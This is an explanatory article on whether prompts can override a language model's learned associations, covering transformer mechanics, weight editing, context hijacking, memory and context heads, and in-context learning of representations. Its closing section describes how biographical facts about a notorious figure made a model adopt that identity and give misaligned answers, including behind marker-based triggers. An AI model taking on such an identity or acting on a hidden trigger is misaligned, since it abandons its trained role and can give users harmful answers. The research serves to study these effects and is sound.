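# Whether context can overwrite a language model's learned associations without retraining

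## What overwriting a learned association would mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the program gives high probability to the words that came next in the training data. In the process, the model learns associations. For example, "hospital" becomes more likely after the word "doctor".

When people use the finished model, its weights usually stay the same from one request to the next, but the context changes. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, definitions, documents, examples and earlier turns of a conversation. It can directly contradict a learned association. For example, a glossary might state that "doctor" means "forest" in this document, and the model then has to answer with weights that still link "doctor" to "hospital".

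Whether the glossary overwrites the association depends on what "overwrite" means, because people use the word for anything from a changed answer to a permanent change in the model. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how a model turns a prompt into a prediction.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. For a passage of three tokens, "the doctor left",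 it comes to:

$$P(\text{the}) \times P(\text{doctor}\mid\text{the}) \times P(\text{left}\mid\text{the doctor})$$

Each factor depends only on the weights and the tokens to the right of the bar, so nobody disputes that context changes the probabilities. The hard question is how much context can change them when the weights favor a different continuation.

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do this computation with a transformer, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the dominant architecture. A transformer first looks up each token in a table and retrieves an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The lookup ignores the surrounding words, so in Barolo's example, "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit. The two vectors are very different once the model has processed each sentence.

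What happens in between is mostly addition. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds two contributions to it, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

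After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more learned matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions, and so it is how a definition early in the prompt can affect a word near the end. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q = W_Q h$, a key $k = W_K h$ and a value $v = W_V h$. It then compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not)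 just put things in Context*, set out the standard calculation. The head first scores how well the query matches each key, with $d_k$ for the length of the key vectors:

$$s(i,j) = (q_i \cdot k_j)\,/\,\sqrt{d_k}$$

Softmax then turns the scores at position $i$ into attention weights:

$$a(i,j) = \frac{e^{s(i,j)}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s(i,m)}}$$

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to those weights and passes on the mixture:

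$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a(i,j)\,v_j$$

Another learned matrix maps that mixture back into the residual stream. In the glossary prompt, a head could put most of its weight at the later "doctor" on "forest" in the definition, and so carry information from "forest" to that position. A head's attention weights at each position sum to one, so putting more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

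The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix. Ferrando and colleagues report a common interpretation of the block as a memory, in which each unit in the middle detects some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own stored vector to the stream when that pattern is present. According to Barolo, these blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

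Experiments support the idea that language models store facts in the weights of their feed-forward layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fed GPT-2 XL factual sentences, such as one about the location of the Space Needle, and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model tended to get the answer wrong. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. At the last token of the name, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. These results cover only one older model and one kind of fact, but they give "stored in the weights" a fairly concrete meaning.

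The split that matters for everything later is between what training fixes and what the model works out afresh.

| Part | Fixed by training | Recomputed for every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The table of token vectors | The sequence of vectors for this text |
| Attention | The matrices for queries, keys, values and output | The queries, keys, values and attention weights |
| Feed-forward | Both matrices | How strongly each unit responds |
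| Prediction | The unembedding matrix | The final vector and the next-token probabilities |

A prompt can alter anything in the right-hand column and nothing in the middle one.

### The doctor and the forest

A learned association is a tendency stored in the fixed part that shows up as a conditional probability in the recomputed part. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, uses the doctor example to measure one. The model completes the phrase "a word related to doctor is" without a glossary, and Wang records how much more probable "hospital" is than "forest". This preference is the prior, which is how strongly the model favors one answer over another when no context contradicts it.

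The challenge comes in a second prompt. It opens with the sentence 'A glossary for this document defines "doctor" as "forest"', and then has the model supply a word related to "doctor" on the strength of the glossary alone. The useful number here is the margin,

$$\log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital}),$$

or in general the log-probability of the answer that the context specifies minus that of the familiar answer. A margin of zero means that the two are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a margin of 2.3 makes "forest" about ten times as likely as "hospital", and a negative margin means that the old association still has the upper hand.

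Even when the margin is positive, the old association may still be reducing it. Wang therefore adds a control that replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has no strong ties to either answer, such as "class", and leaves "forest" and "hospital" unchanged. Residual interference is how much smaller the margin is with "doctor" than with the control word.

### Supplying information and changing weights

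People can contradict what a model has learned by giving it an instruction, a definition like the glossary entry, or a document that states a different fact. They can also show it examples, such as film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, and let it continue the pattern. All of these are hard prompts, which *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as prompts made of real tokens that require no change to the weights. When a model adapts its behaviour to such material, researchers call it in-context learning.

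A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors placed in front of the embedded text. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) adjust these vectors by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a model, while keeping the model's weights fixed. For their largest model, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long has 20,480 adjustable numbers. The vectors need not match the embedding of any real token, so a soft prompt generally can't be typed into a chat window. It counts as context here because the model's weights don't change, but it still involves training, and results about soft prompts don't automatically carry over to ordinary text.

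Weight updates also come in several kinds. Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and lets every weight change. Low-rank adapters are cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and train only an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W_0$ but far fewer free numbers behind it. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this shrank the file to be stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

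Direct editing goes after a single association. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues compute a vector $k_*$ that represents the subject inside one middle feed-forward block, and a vector $v_*$ that would lead the model to output "Paris". They then make the smallest suitable change to that block's second matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \quad \text{chosen so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

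The formula uses the matrix $C$, which summarises the other inputs that the block normally receives, to limit damage to other memories. The vector $\Lambda$ scales with the gap between the old output and the desired one. The formula gives the new weight matrix directly, without any gradient steps on the weights.

Context overrides a learned association when the model's answer follows the context instead of the association, while the weights stay the same. Overwriting replaces the stored association itself, so the change remains after the context is gone. Adapters complicate this distinction because they are weight updates that can be undone. An adapter changes the model's behaviour for every prompt, even when the text contains no reminder, but subtracting its update $BA$ restores the original matrix, including the old associations.

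### Five things "overwrite" can mean

In everyday use, the word has a looser meaning: people say that a prompt has overwritten an association when the answer changes, as when the model reads the glossary and outputs "forest". A model's context-following rate is the share of such conflicts in which it gives the answer stated in the context. This is the easiest outcome to measure and requires no access to the model's internals, but it is also the least informative, because it doesn't show by how much the context's answer beat the learned one.

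A stricter standard is that the old association no longer affects the probabilities. The model must favor "forest" over "hospital" by as much as it would if the defined word were neutral. Wang points out that this interference can be "invisible to ordinary accuracy". In one small model, the margin was about 8 with "doctor" and nearly 17 with "class", but the answer was "forest" in both cases. Meeting this standard would not require the model to lose the association. A glossary applies to one document, and Wang argues that a model should keep its ordinary knowledge for use elsewhere.

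Others examine whether the model's internal representation has changed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave the model Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of familiar words, such as "apple" and "bird", ordered by a random walk on an invented grid. With enough of this text, the arrangement of the model's vectors for the words came to match the grid. They then put the days of the week in a scrambled ring. The familiar weekly circle stayed in place along the two directions in which the vectors varied most, and the new ring appeared in the next two. The model did well at the task once it had enough context. So a model can give the new answers while the old structure remains the most prominent one in its representations, which a test of answers alone would miss.

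The most demanding standard a prompt could meet is that the model uses the new association, drawing inferences from it and keeping to it when challenged. A changed representation doesn't guarantee this. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) distinguish representations that causally affect a response from "inert" ones, which researchers can detect but which don't affect it. In their experiments with open-weight models, the structures learned from random walks were largely inert when a follow-up task depended on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also test resistance to pressure. If a model has taken on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they check whether it uses that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and whether it maintains the claim in an argument with a second model.

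Another test is whether the change persists after the context is gone, which a prompt fails by definition. The model's probabilities depend only on its weights and the tokens in its context. Reading the glossary changes no weights, so once the glossary is removed, the same question gets exactly the probabilities it had before. A chat product's memory feature is no exception if it saves text and inserts it into later conversations, because that text is also context. Weight updates can pass this test but may fail others. For example, a direct edit lasts, but it may leave the model with one altered fact that fits badly with related facts.

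If "overwrite" means a lasting replacement, context can't do it, and we don't need an experiment to know that. The dispute is about the other four outcomes: the model's answer, the influence of the old association, the representation, and use under challenge.

One view is that context can override what a model learned, at least in capable models. Early evidence for this came from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), in which large models followed examples with flipped labels that contradicted their priors. Another view is that context only selects among things that training already put in the model. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) supports this view, arguing that pretraining determines how any input can move the model's internal state. A third view is that the outcome depends on the case. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric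 Conflict* (2026) reports that models' tendency to follow context varies with how well known the fact is, how the conflict arises and how the question is framed.

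## How context changes what a transformer recalls

The three views differ on how much context can change what a model recalls, but in all three the prompt supplies the vectors that the fixed weights act on, which affects which association the model retrieves. The prompt can do this without contradicting the old answer.

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues put a true sentence before this prompt, stating that the tower is not in Chicago. GPT-2 then completed the prompt with "Chicago". Gemma-2B made the same mistake, and LLaMA-7B did too when the sentence was repeated eight times. They call this context hijacking. The added text is accurate and would not confuse a human reader, but it changes the fact that the model retrieves.

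Jiang and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 prompts that Meng and colleagues built for their editing experiments. Each prompt comes with a true and a false answer, such as "Paris" and "Guam" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Jiang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before the prompt, repeating it up to five times or leaving it out, and computed the efficacy score, the share of prompts where the false answer is more probable than the true one. The score rose markedly with the first sentence and kept rising with further copies. The score compares only two words, so a false answer can count as a success without being the model's most probable output.

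The opposite instruction, "Do not think of Paris", also backfired by making the models favor the true answer more often. In another variant, for prompts about people's languages, the added sentence named a country instead of a language, such as "France" instead of "French". Recall still shifted in both directions, so the models can't simply have been copying a word from the prompt.

### Latent concept association

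Jiang and colleagues suggest that factual recall works like an associative memory, in which individual words act as clues to a stored item, whatever the sentence around them means. To study this they invented a small task, latent concept association. Each word in it is a list of $m$ yes-or-no concepts, which makes $2^m$ words in all. The Hamming distance $D$ between two words is the number of concepts on which they differ. To make an example, a program picks an answer $z^*$ at random and draws context words $z$ from this distribution:

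$$p(z\mid z^*) = \omega\,\pi(z\mid z^*) + (1-\omega)\,\text{Unif}(z), \qquad \pi(z\mid z^*) \propto e^{-D(z,z^*)/\beta}$$

With probability $\omega$, the program draws an informative word. This word is never the answer itself, but words closer to the answer are more likely to be drawn, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. With probability $1-\omega$, the program picks any word at random, as noise. A transformer then has to predict the answer from the context words.

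Suppose there are three concepts, French, capital and European, in that order, so that Paris is 111 and Chicago is 000. The other six codes can also be real places. For example, Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, is 110, and Kourou, a smaller town there, is 100. With $\beta = 1$ and no noise, about 71% of the context words differ from the answer by one concept, 26% by two and 3% by all three.

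A transformer with a single attention layer can solve the task. In the solution that Jiang and colleagues construct, attention gives every position equal weight, so its output is just the average of the context words' embeddings. The value matrix does the actual recall. Writing $E(t)$ for the embedding of word $t$ and $N_1(t)$ for the words one concept away from it, they set:

$$W_V = \sum_t E(t)\Big(\sum_{t'\in N_1(t)} E(t')\Big)^{\top}$$

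Each term measures how much of the average comes from the neighbours of $t$, and writes that amount in the direction of $t$. The embeddings are at right angles to one another and have length one, so the terms don't interfere. The score of a word is then the share of the context that lies one concept away from it:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{t'\in N_1(t)} \alpha_{t'}$$

where $\alpha_{t'}$ is the fraction of context words that are $t'$. If the context consists of Rome, Lyon and Cayenne, all three are neighbours of Paris, and Paris wins. Adding Tokyo twice, Milan once and Kourou once changes the result:

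| Word | Concepts | One concept away | Score with Rome, Lyon, Cayenne | Score after adding Tokyo (twice), Milan, Kourou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 111 | Rome, Lyon, Cayenne | 3/3 | 3/7 |
| Chicago | 000 | Kourou, Tokyo, Milan | 0 | 4/7 |
| Lyon | 101 | Milan, Paris, Kourou | 0 | 2/7 |
| Rome | 011 | Paris, Milan, Tokyo | 0 | 3/7 |
| Cayenne | 110 | Tokyo, Kourou, Paris | 0 | 3/7 |
| Tokyo | 010 | Cayenne, Chicago, Rome | 2/3 | 2/7 |
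| Milan | 001 | Lyon, Rome, Chicago | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| Kourou | 100 | Chicago, Cayenne, Lyon | 2/3 | 2/7 |

The answer is now Chicago, even though "Chicago" never appeared, much as "France" could raise the score of "French". In a long context made up only of clues for Paris, the score of Paris would approach 0.71 and that of its nearest rivals 0.50. Recall therefore becomes more reliable as genuine clues are added and less reliable as misleading ones are added.

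The value matrix matters because attention alone can only blend the context words. If the matrix left every vector unchanged, the model would output the most frequent context word, so three mentions of Lyon would produce "Lyon". Jiang and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on the task and found value matrices close to their formula. Replacing a trained model's value matrix with the constructed one lowered accuracy little compared with replacing it with a random one. When only words that shared a particular concept with the answer were informative, the model learned to concentrate its attention on those words. When the researchers mixed context words for a true and a false answer, the trained model shifted towards the false answer as the share of words for it grew.

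This shows how hijacking could happen, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 works this way. The task doesn't include word order, so it can't represent "not", and large models have many layers that could do something more sophisticated. Jiang and colleagues offer this account as a partial explanation.

### Words that gain probability by appearing

Context also affects recall through a crude form of copying. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models a context followed by an unrelated or loosely related question. Any token in the context became more probable as an answer, even a single random one. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such tokens usually start with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the context could multiply these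 by 10 to 100.

Niu and colleagues call the effect contextual entrainment. In induction, a well-known kind of copying, a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Entrainment doesn't need A to appear again. It still depends on meaning, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When a model is asked which continent Greece is in, the false statement that Japan is in Africa pulls it towards "Africa" more than the true statement that Japan is in Asia pulls it towards "Asia".

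These side effects can also help. On its own, a sentence about the language spoken in Argentina led Llama-3.1-8B to answer with words such as "love" and "football", apparently treating "the language of" as a figure of speech. When a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia came first, the model's top answers included "Spanish". The added sentence made clear that the answer should be a language, without containing the answer itself.

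### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for the parts of a model that favour a memorised fact and those that favour a prompt contradicting it. Their prompts gave a country the wrong capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They multiplied each attention head's contribution to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to measure how much the head adds to the scores of "London" and "Warsaw". Among the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, they identified one in layer 15 that favoured the memorised city and one in layer 19 that favoured the city in the prompt. Multiplying the first head's value vectors by −0.7, which reverses its contribution, made the model give the prompt's city in 88% of cases and the memorised one in 4%. Getting the model to give the memorised city was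 harder, and they warn that the mechanism doesn't necessarily generalise to other tasks.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, call the two kinds memory heads and context heads. They disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace what happens when a prompt names Rome as the capital of France:

1. Feed-forward blocks in the early layers enrich the vectors of words such as "France" with related information.
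2. Attention carries the question to the last position, first what it asks for and then the country.
3. In later layers, memory heads extract "Paris" from the country's vector and context heads copy "Rome" from the prompt.

The memorised answer and the answer from the prompt conflict in the last step, when memory heads and context heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. Across eight models, removing selected context heads raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Removing selected memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

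An attention head may favor a memorized answer by suppressing the competing answer in the context rather than by retrieving the memorized one. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the smallest GPT-2 model on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favored the prompt's false answer (here "Google") over the true one ("Apple") in 96% of 10,000 such cases. The two heads that did most to support the true answer mainly attended to the false one and lowered its score. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied just these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the true answer won in 50% of cases instead of 4%.

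These heads might suppress copying in general, as *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests. In that case they would also suppress a true statement in the prompt, and it would be a mistake to call them factual. Heads may also be less specialised in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main GPT-2 results but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Studies of heads also often leave out the feed-forward blocks, where earlier work located much of factual recall. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies conflicts between two memorised facts, acknowledges this gap in its own experiments.

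### Why heads switch roles

What an attention head does depends on the prompt, because heads in later layers read the residual stream after earlier heads have changed it. This makes it hard to use a few heads as a switch between memory and context. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) contradicted facts in Gemma-2b in two ways, with a single false sentence and with a coherent paragraph of invented supporting details. They ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the context's answer in the single-sentence case. For two of the top four heads, removal lowered that probability when the context was the paragraph. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for example, raised it by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

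Interventions that worked individually also interfered with each other. With the paragraph in the context, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

Li and colleagues explain the switching with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. It has to recall facts, such as the capital of China, and also do induction, repeating whatever followed a trigger word earlier in the text. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent can store both skills in the second head's value and output matrices. One part of the stored matrix copies the word that the head reads, and another maps a subject to its memorised answer. If a prompt calls for both, the copied word wins when

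$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

Here $C_1$ sets how strongly the second head attends to the word after the trigger, and $C_2$ how strongly it attends to the subject. $C_3$ sets how strongly the matrix copies, and $C_4$ how strongly it recalls. With $C_1 = 2$ and the other three at 1, copying outweighs recall by 7.4 to 2.7. The head in the first layer marks the word after the trigger. Without that head, $e^{C_1}$ drops to 1 and recall outweighs copying, even though the second head is unchanged. The same weights can therefore act as either a context head or a memory head, depending on the situation.

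No single head can therefore be treated as a reliable switch, but groups of heads can still give considerable control. Li and colleagues choose heads whose effects have the same direction in every type of conflict, record their outputs in a first run of the model, and add scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. In Gemma-2b, this raised the model's accuracy at giving memorised answers when the context contained a false paragraph from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six kinds of fact.

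More recent evidence also supports a limited division of labor. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied three model families with 3 to 4 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. Largely the same late-layer heads mattered in both versions. Suppressing five context heads cut the base models' context-following rate by 0.31 to 0.83, while suppressing five random late heads barely changed it. They ran this test on single-sentence conflicts, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that heads can change roles when the context is a paragraph instead.

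### Separating association from meaning

A word can become more probable just because it or an associated word appears in the context, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model understood the new information. Negating the sentence is one way to check, since it leaves almost every word in place. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) did this in *Memory vs. Context?*, using the capitals prompts with Pythia models of several sizes. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the wrong city than to the real capital, both when the question came straight after the statement and when about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells separated the two.

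| Pythia model | "is London" | "is not London" | "is London", then prose | "is not London", then prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% | 95% | 83% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% | 93% | 64% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% | 62% | 26% |

For the smallest model, the word "not" makes almost no difference. Its answers appear to follow the context, but they would look the same if the prompt had asserted the opposite. In the largest model, negation lowers the share from 51% to 9%, so the meaning of the sentence clearly contributes. But adding a paragraph about plant cells raises the share back to 26%, and in the 2.8-billion-parameter model the same paragraph raises it from 9% to 64%. Hijacking by negation therefore weakens with size in this model family but doesn't disappear, and irrelevant text between a statement and a question can have a large effect.

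The glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" needs the same kind of control. If the model answers "forest", part of the margin in favor of that answer may come from the definition and part from the word's presence in the prompt. A glossary stating that "doctor" does not mean "forest" would help separate these effects, as would a prompt that mentions a forest without defining anything. Only the part of the margin that disappears under these controls is evidence that the model used the definition.

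## The view that context can override what was learned

Reversed labels test whether a model has used new information in its prompt, because word associations alone can't easily produce the same answers. Suppose a prompt contains 32 film reviews, half of them favorable, with the label "negative" after each favorable review and "positive" after each unfavorable one. Each label appears 16 times, so neither has an advantage from appearing more often. If the model then labels new favorable reviews "negative", it has picked up the reversed pattern and followed it despite the ordinary meaning of the words.

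### Following reversed labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* reports this test on five families of models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. The researchers used tasks with two possible labels, such as judging film reviews or detecting hate speech. They reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt, from none to all, but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples should score low.

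The average accuracy of one large OpenAI model fell from about 90% to 22.5% when every label in its examples was reversed. Google's summary of *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* gives this result for code-davinci-002, while the paper gives it for text-davinci-002. A model that ignored the examples would have stayed near 90%, and one that was only confused by them would have fallen towards 50%, the score for guessing. To score well below 50%, a model has to recognize the right answer most of the time and then give the other one.

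A rough calculation shows how often. If the model recognizes the true class with probability $a$ and applies the reversed labels in a share $f$ of cases, its expected accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

With $a = 0.903$, the accuracy without reversed labels, a score of 22.5% gives $f \approx 0.84$. The model would follow the examples in about five cases out of six, assuming that the reversed labels didn't make it worse at judging the text itself.

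PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy barely changed as more labels were made wrong, and it often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that small models never flip their labels coherently. In one task, though, with the labels "subjective" and "objective", accuracy dropped in models of every size. The researchers couldn't explain this, but training may have tied those two labels less firmly to particular sentences.

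The researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", which were neutral like the word "class" in the glossary experiment. Large models lost little accuracy. On film reviews, the medium-sized text-curie-001 was 74 percentage points more accurate with neutral labels than with reversed ones. So it could learn a pattern from 32 examples, but not when the labels already meant the opposite. The gap was smaller in the largest models but didn't disappear, so the old meanings still reduced their accuracy.

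Context can also supply a pattern that training is unlikely to have stored. In another experiment, each example was a list of 16 numbers, labeled by which side of an unstated boundary it fell on. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by at most 9. The paper also cites theoretical work in which transformers run something like gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. But when the researchers swapped every word in the input texts for another word, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every task.

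The researchers conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges with size. But the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, only fell to chance, and they classify it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the conclusion partly circular. How readily a model follows context over its priors also partly depends on its training. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after further training on tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning), never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the lost ability, although that training included no reversed labels.

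### Words on an invented grid

A model could follow reversed labels while its internal representation of the words stayed the same. Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the view, because the random walks they gave Llama-3.1-8B rearranged its representations too. Each walk moved between horizontal or vertical neighbors on a four-by-four grid of unrelated words, and the model had to continue it with a neighbor of the last word. Nothing in ordinary English makes "sand" likely to follow "apple", so the model had to get the neighbors from the prompt.

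To track the change inside the model, Park and colleagues averaged the vectors of each word over the most recent stretch of text and computed the Dirichlet energy. This is the total squared distance between the vectors of words that are neighbors on the grid:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbors } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

The energy is low when the model's vectors for neighboring words on the grid are close together. For example, suppose "apple", "sand" and "math" are in a row and each vector is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 3 and 1, the energy is the sum of the squared differences between neighbors, 9 + 4 = 13. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, the energy drops to 2. It would be zero if all the vectors were identical, but they wouldn't represent a grid, so Park and colleagues also measured the energy after standardizing the vectors. The results were similar but noisier.

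As the walk grew longer, the energy fell to its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. The turning point came later on larger grids. The change also built up through the layers. In a version with the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected from their usual meanings, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring.

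Park and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement affects the model's predictions. They moved a word's vector to another word's position along the two main directions of the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the move. They describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

They qualify this result for words that already have a strong order, such as the days of the week. When the prompt put the days in a scrambled ring, their familiar circle stayed dominant, and the energy fell only in the two lesser directions that held the new ring. The model at first predicted days in calendar order. That tendency soon weakened sharply, but the model needed considerably more context to settle on the new order.

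### Map or copying

The grid task may not require a map of the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that induction, the copying of whatever followed a word earlier, would be enough, because consecutive words in a walk are always neighbors. The intact model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Disabling the 32 heads that did most of the copying cut this to about 0.40, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

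The grid arrangement remained after the loss of those copying heads, so a model can have the arrangement and still do the task badly. The arrangement may be a by-product. Some heads carry information from each token to the next, and in a walk the previous word is always a neighbor, so each word's average vector picks up a little of its neighbors' vectors. The post's experiment started with 16 random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbors. This single step produced a recognizable grid. The post acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid appears only after a long stretch of text.

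Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that copying can't be the whole explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, Llama-3.1-8B represented both structures at once, in separate directions, whereas they would expect pure copying to produce a single blend. They also took the model's internal state at the end of a grid walk and inserted it at the end of a ring walk. In late layers, this almost fully switched the model's preference to grid neighbors, including pairs that had never been adjacent in the ring walk.

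Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the overall structure work together. The separate directions are better evidence for this than the inserted state, which came from a model that had just read a grid walk. In a late layer, that state would already contain a prediction of the next word, and the prediction would carry over whether copying or inference had produced it.

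### Using what the context taught

If context has given "apple" a new place among other words, the model should be able to use that place in tasks other than continuing the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested this with two tasks on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, using words arranged on grids and along lines.

The first task added only a short delay. The models continued the walk reliably when it formed the start of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. The internal arrangement was about equally clear in both cases, so the models had formed the representation but didn't use it well a few tokens later.

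The second task, adaptive world modeling, required the models to reason about positions. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. They reached about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid and generally struggled elsewhere. For a simpler rule, moving down one row, picking any word seen next to the given word would have scored about 33%.

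The models had more trouble inferring the grid than applying the rule. Some of them scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, showed a similar gap. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 mostly handled the delay in the first task, and some did fairly well on the second when the words were arranged along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when given an explicit description of the grid. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may infer the grid more reliably. Still, the comparison favors stating a new association outright in a prompt, as a glossary does, over leaving the model to infer it from sample text.

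### Taking on another identity

Examples can also override a chat model's identity as an AI assistant, which developers train into it deliberately. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues put short questions and answers about a notorious historical figure into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. Each answer was a true and harmless fact, such as the figure's birthplace or favorite music. They then asked the model about itself, with questions such as its name and year of birth. With about six of these facts in the context, it answered as the historical figure half the time.

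The change also spread to topics that the facts didn't mention. On questions about subjects such as gender roles or ruling the world, a score for how well the answers matched those of a well-behaved assistant fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The team also made the new identity conditional by putting markers around the biographical facts and mixing in unmarked answers from an ordinary assistant. The model then took on the identity mainly when the new question had the markers. Swapping which answers had markers reversed the effect.

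In a follow-up, Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine identities on thirteen models and found that three to ten facts were enough to push adoption of an identity past the halfway point. Facts about harmless figures produced full adoption but almost no harmful answers, so the harmful answers depended on who the facts described.

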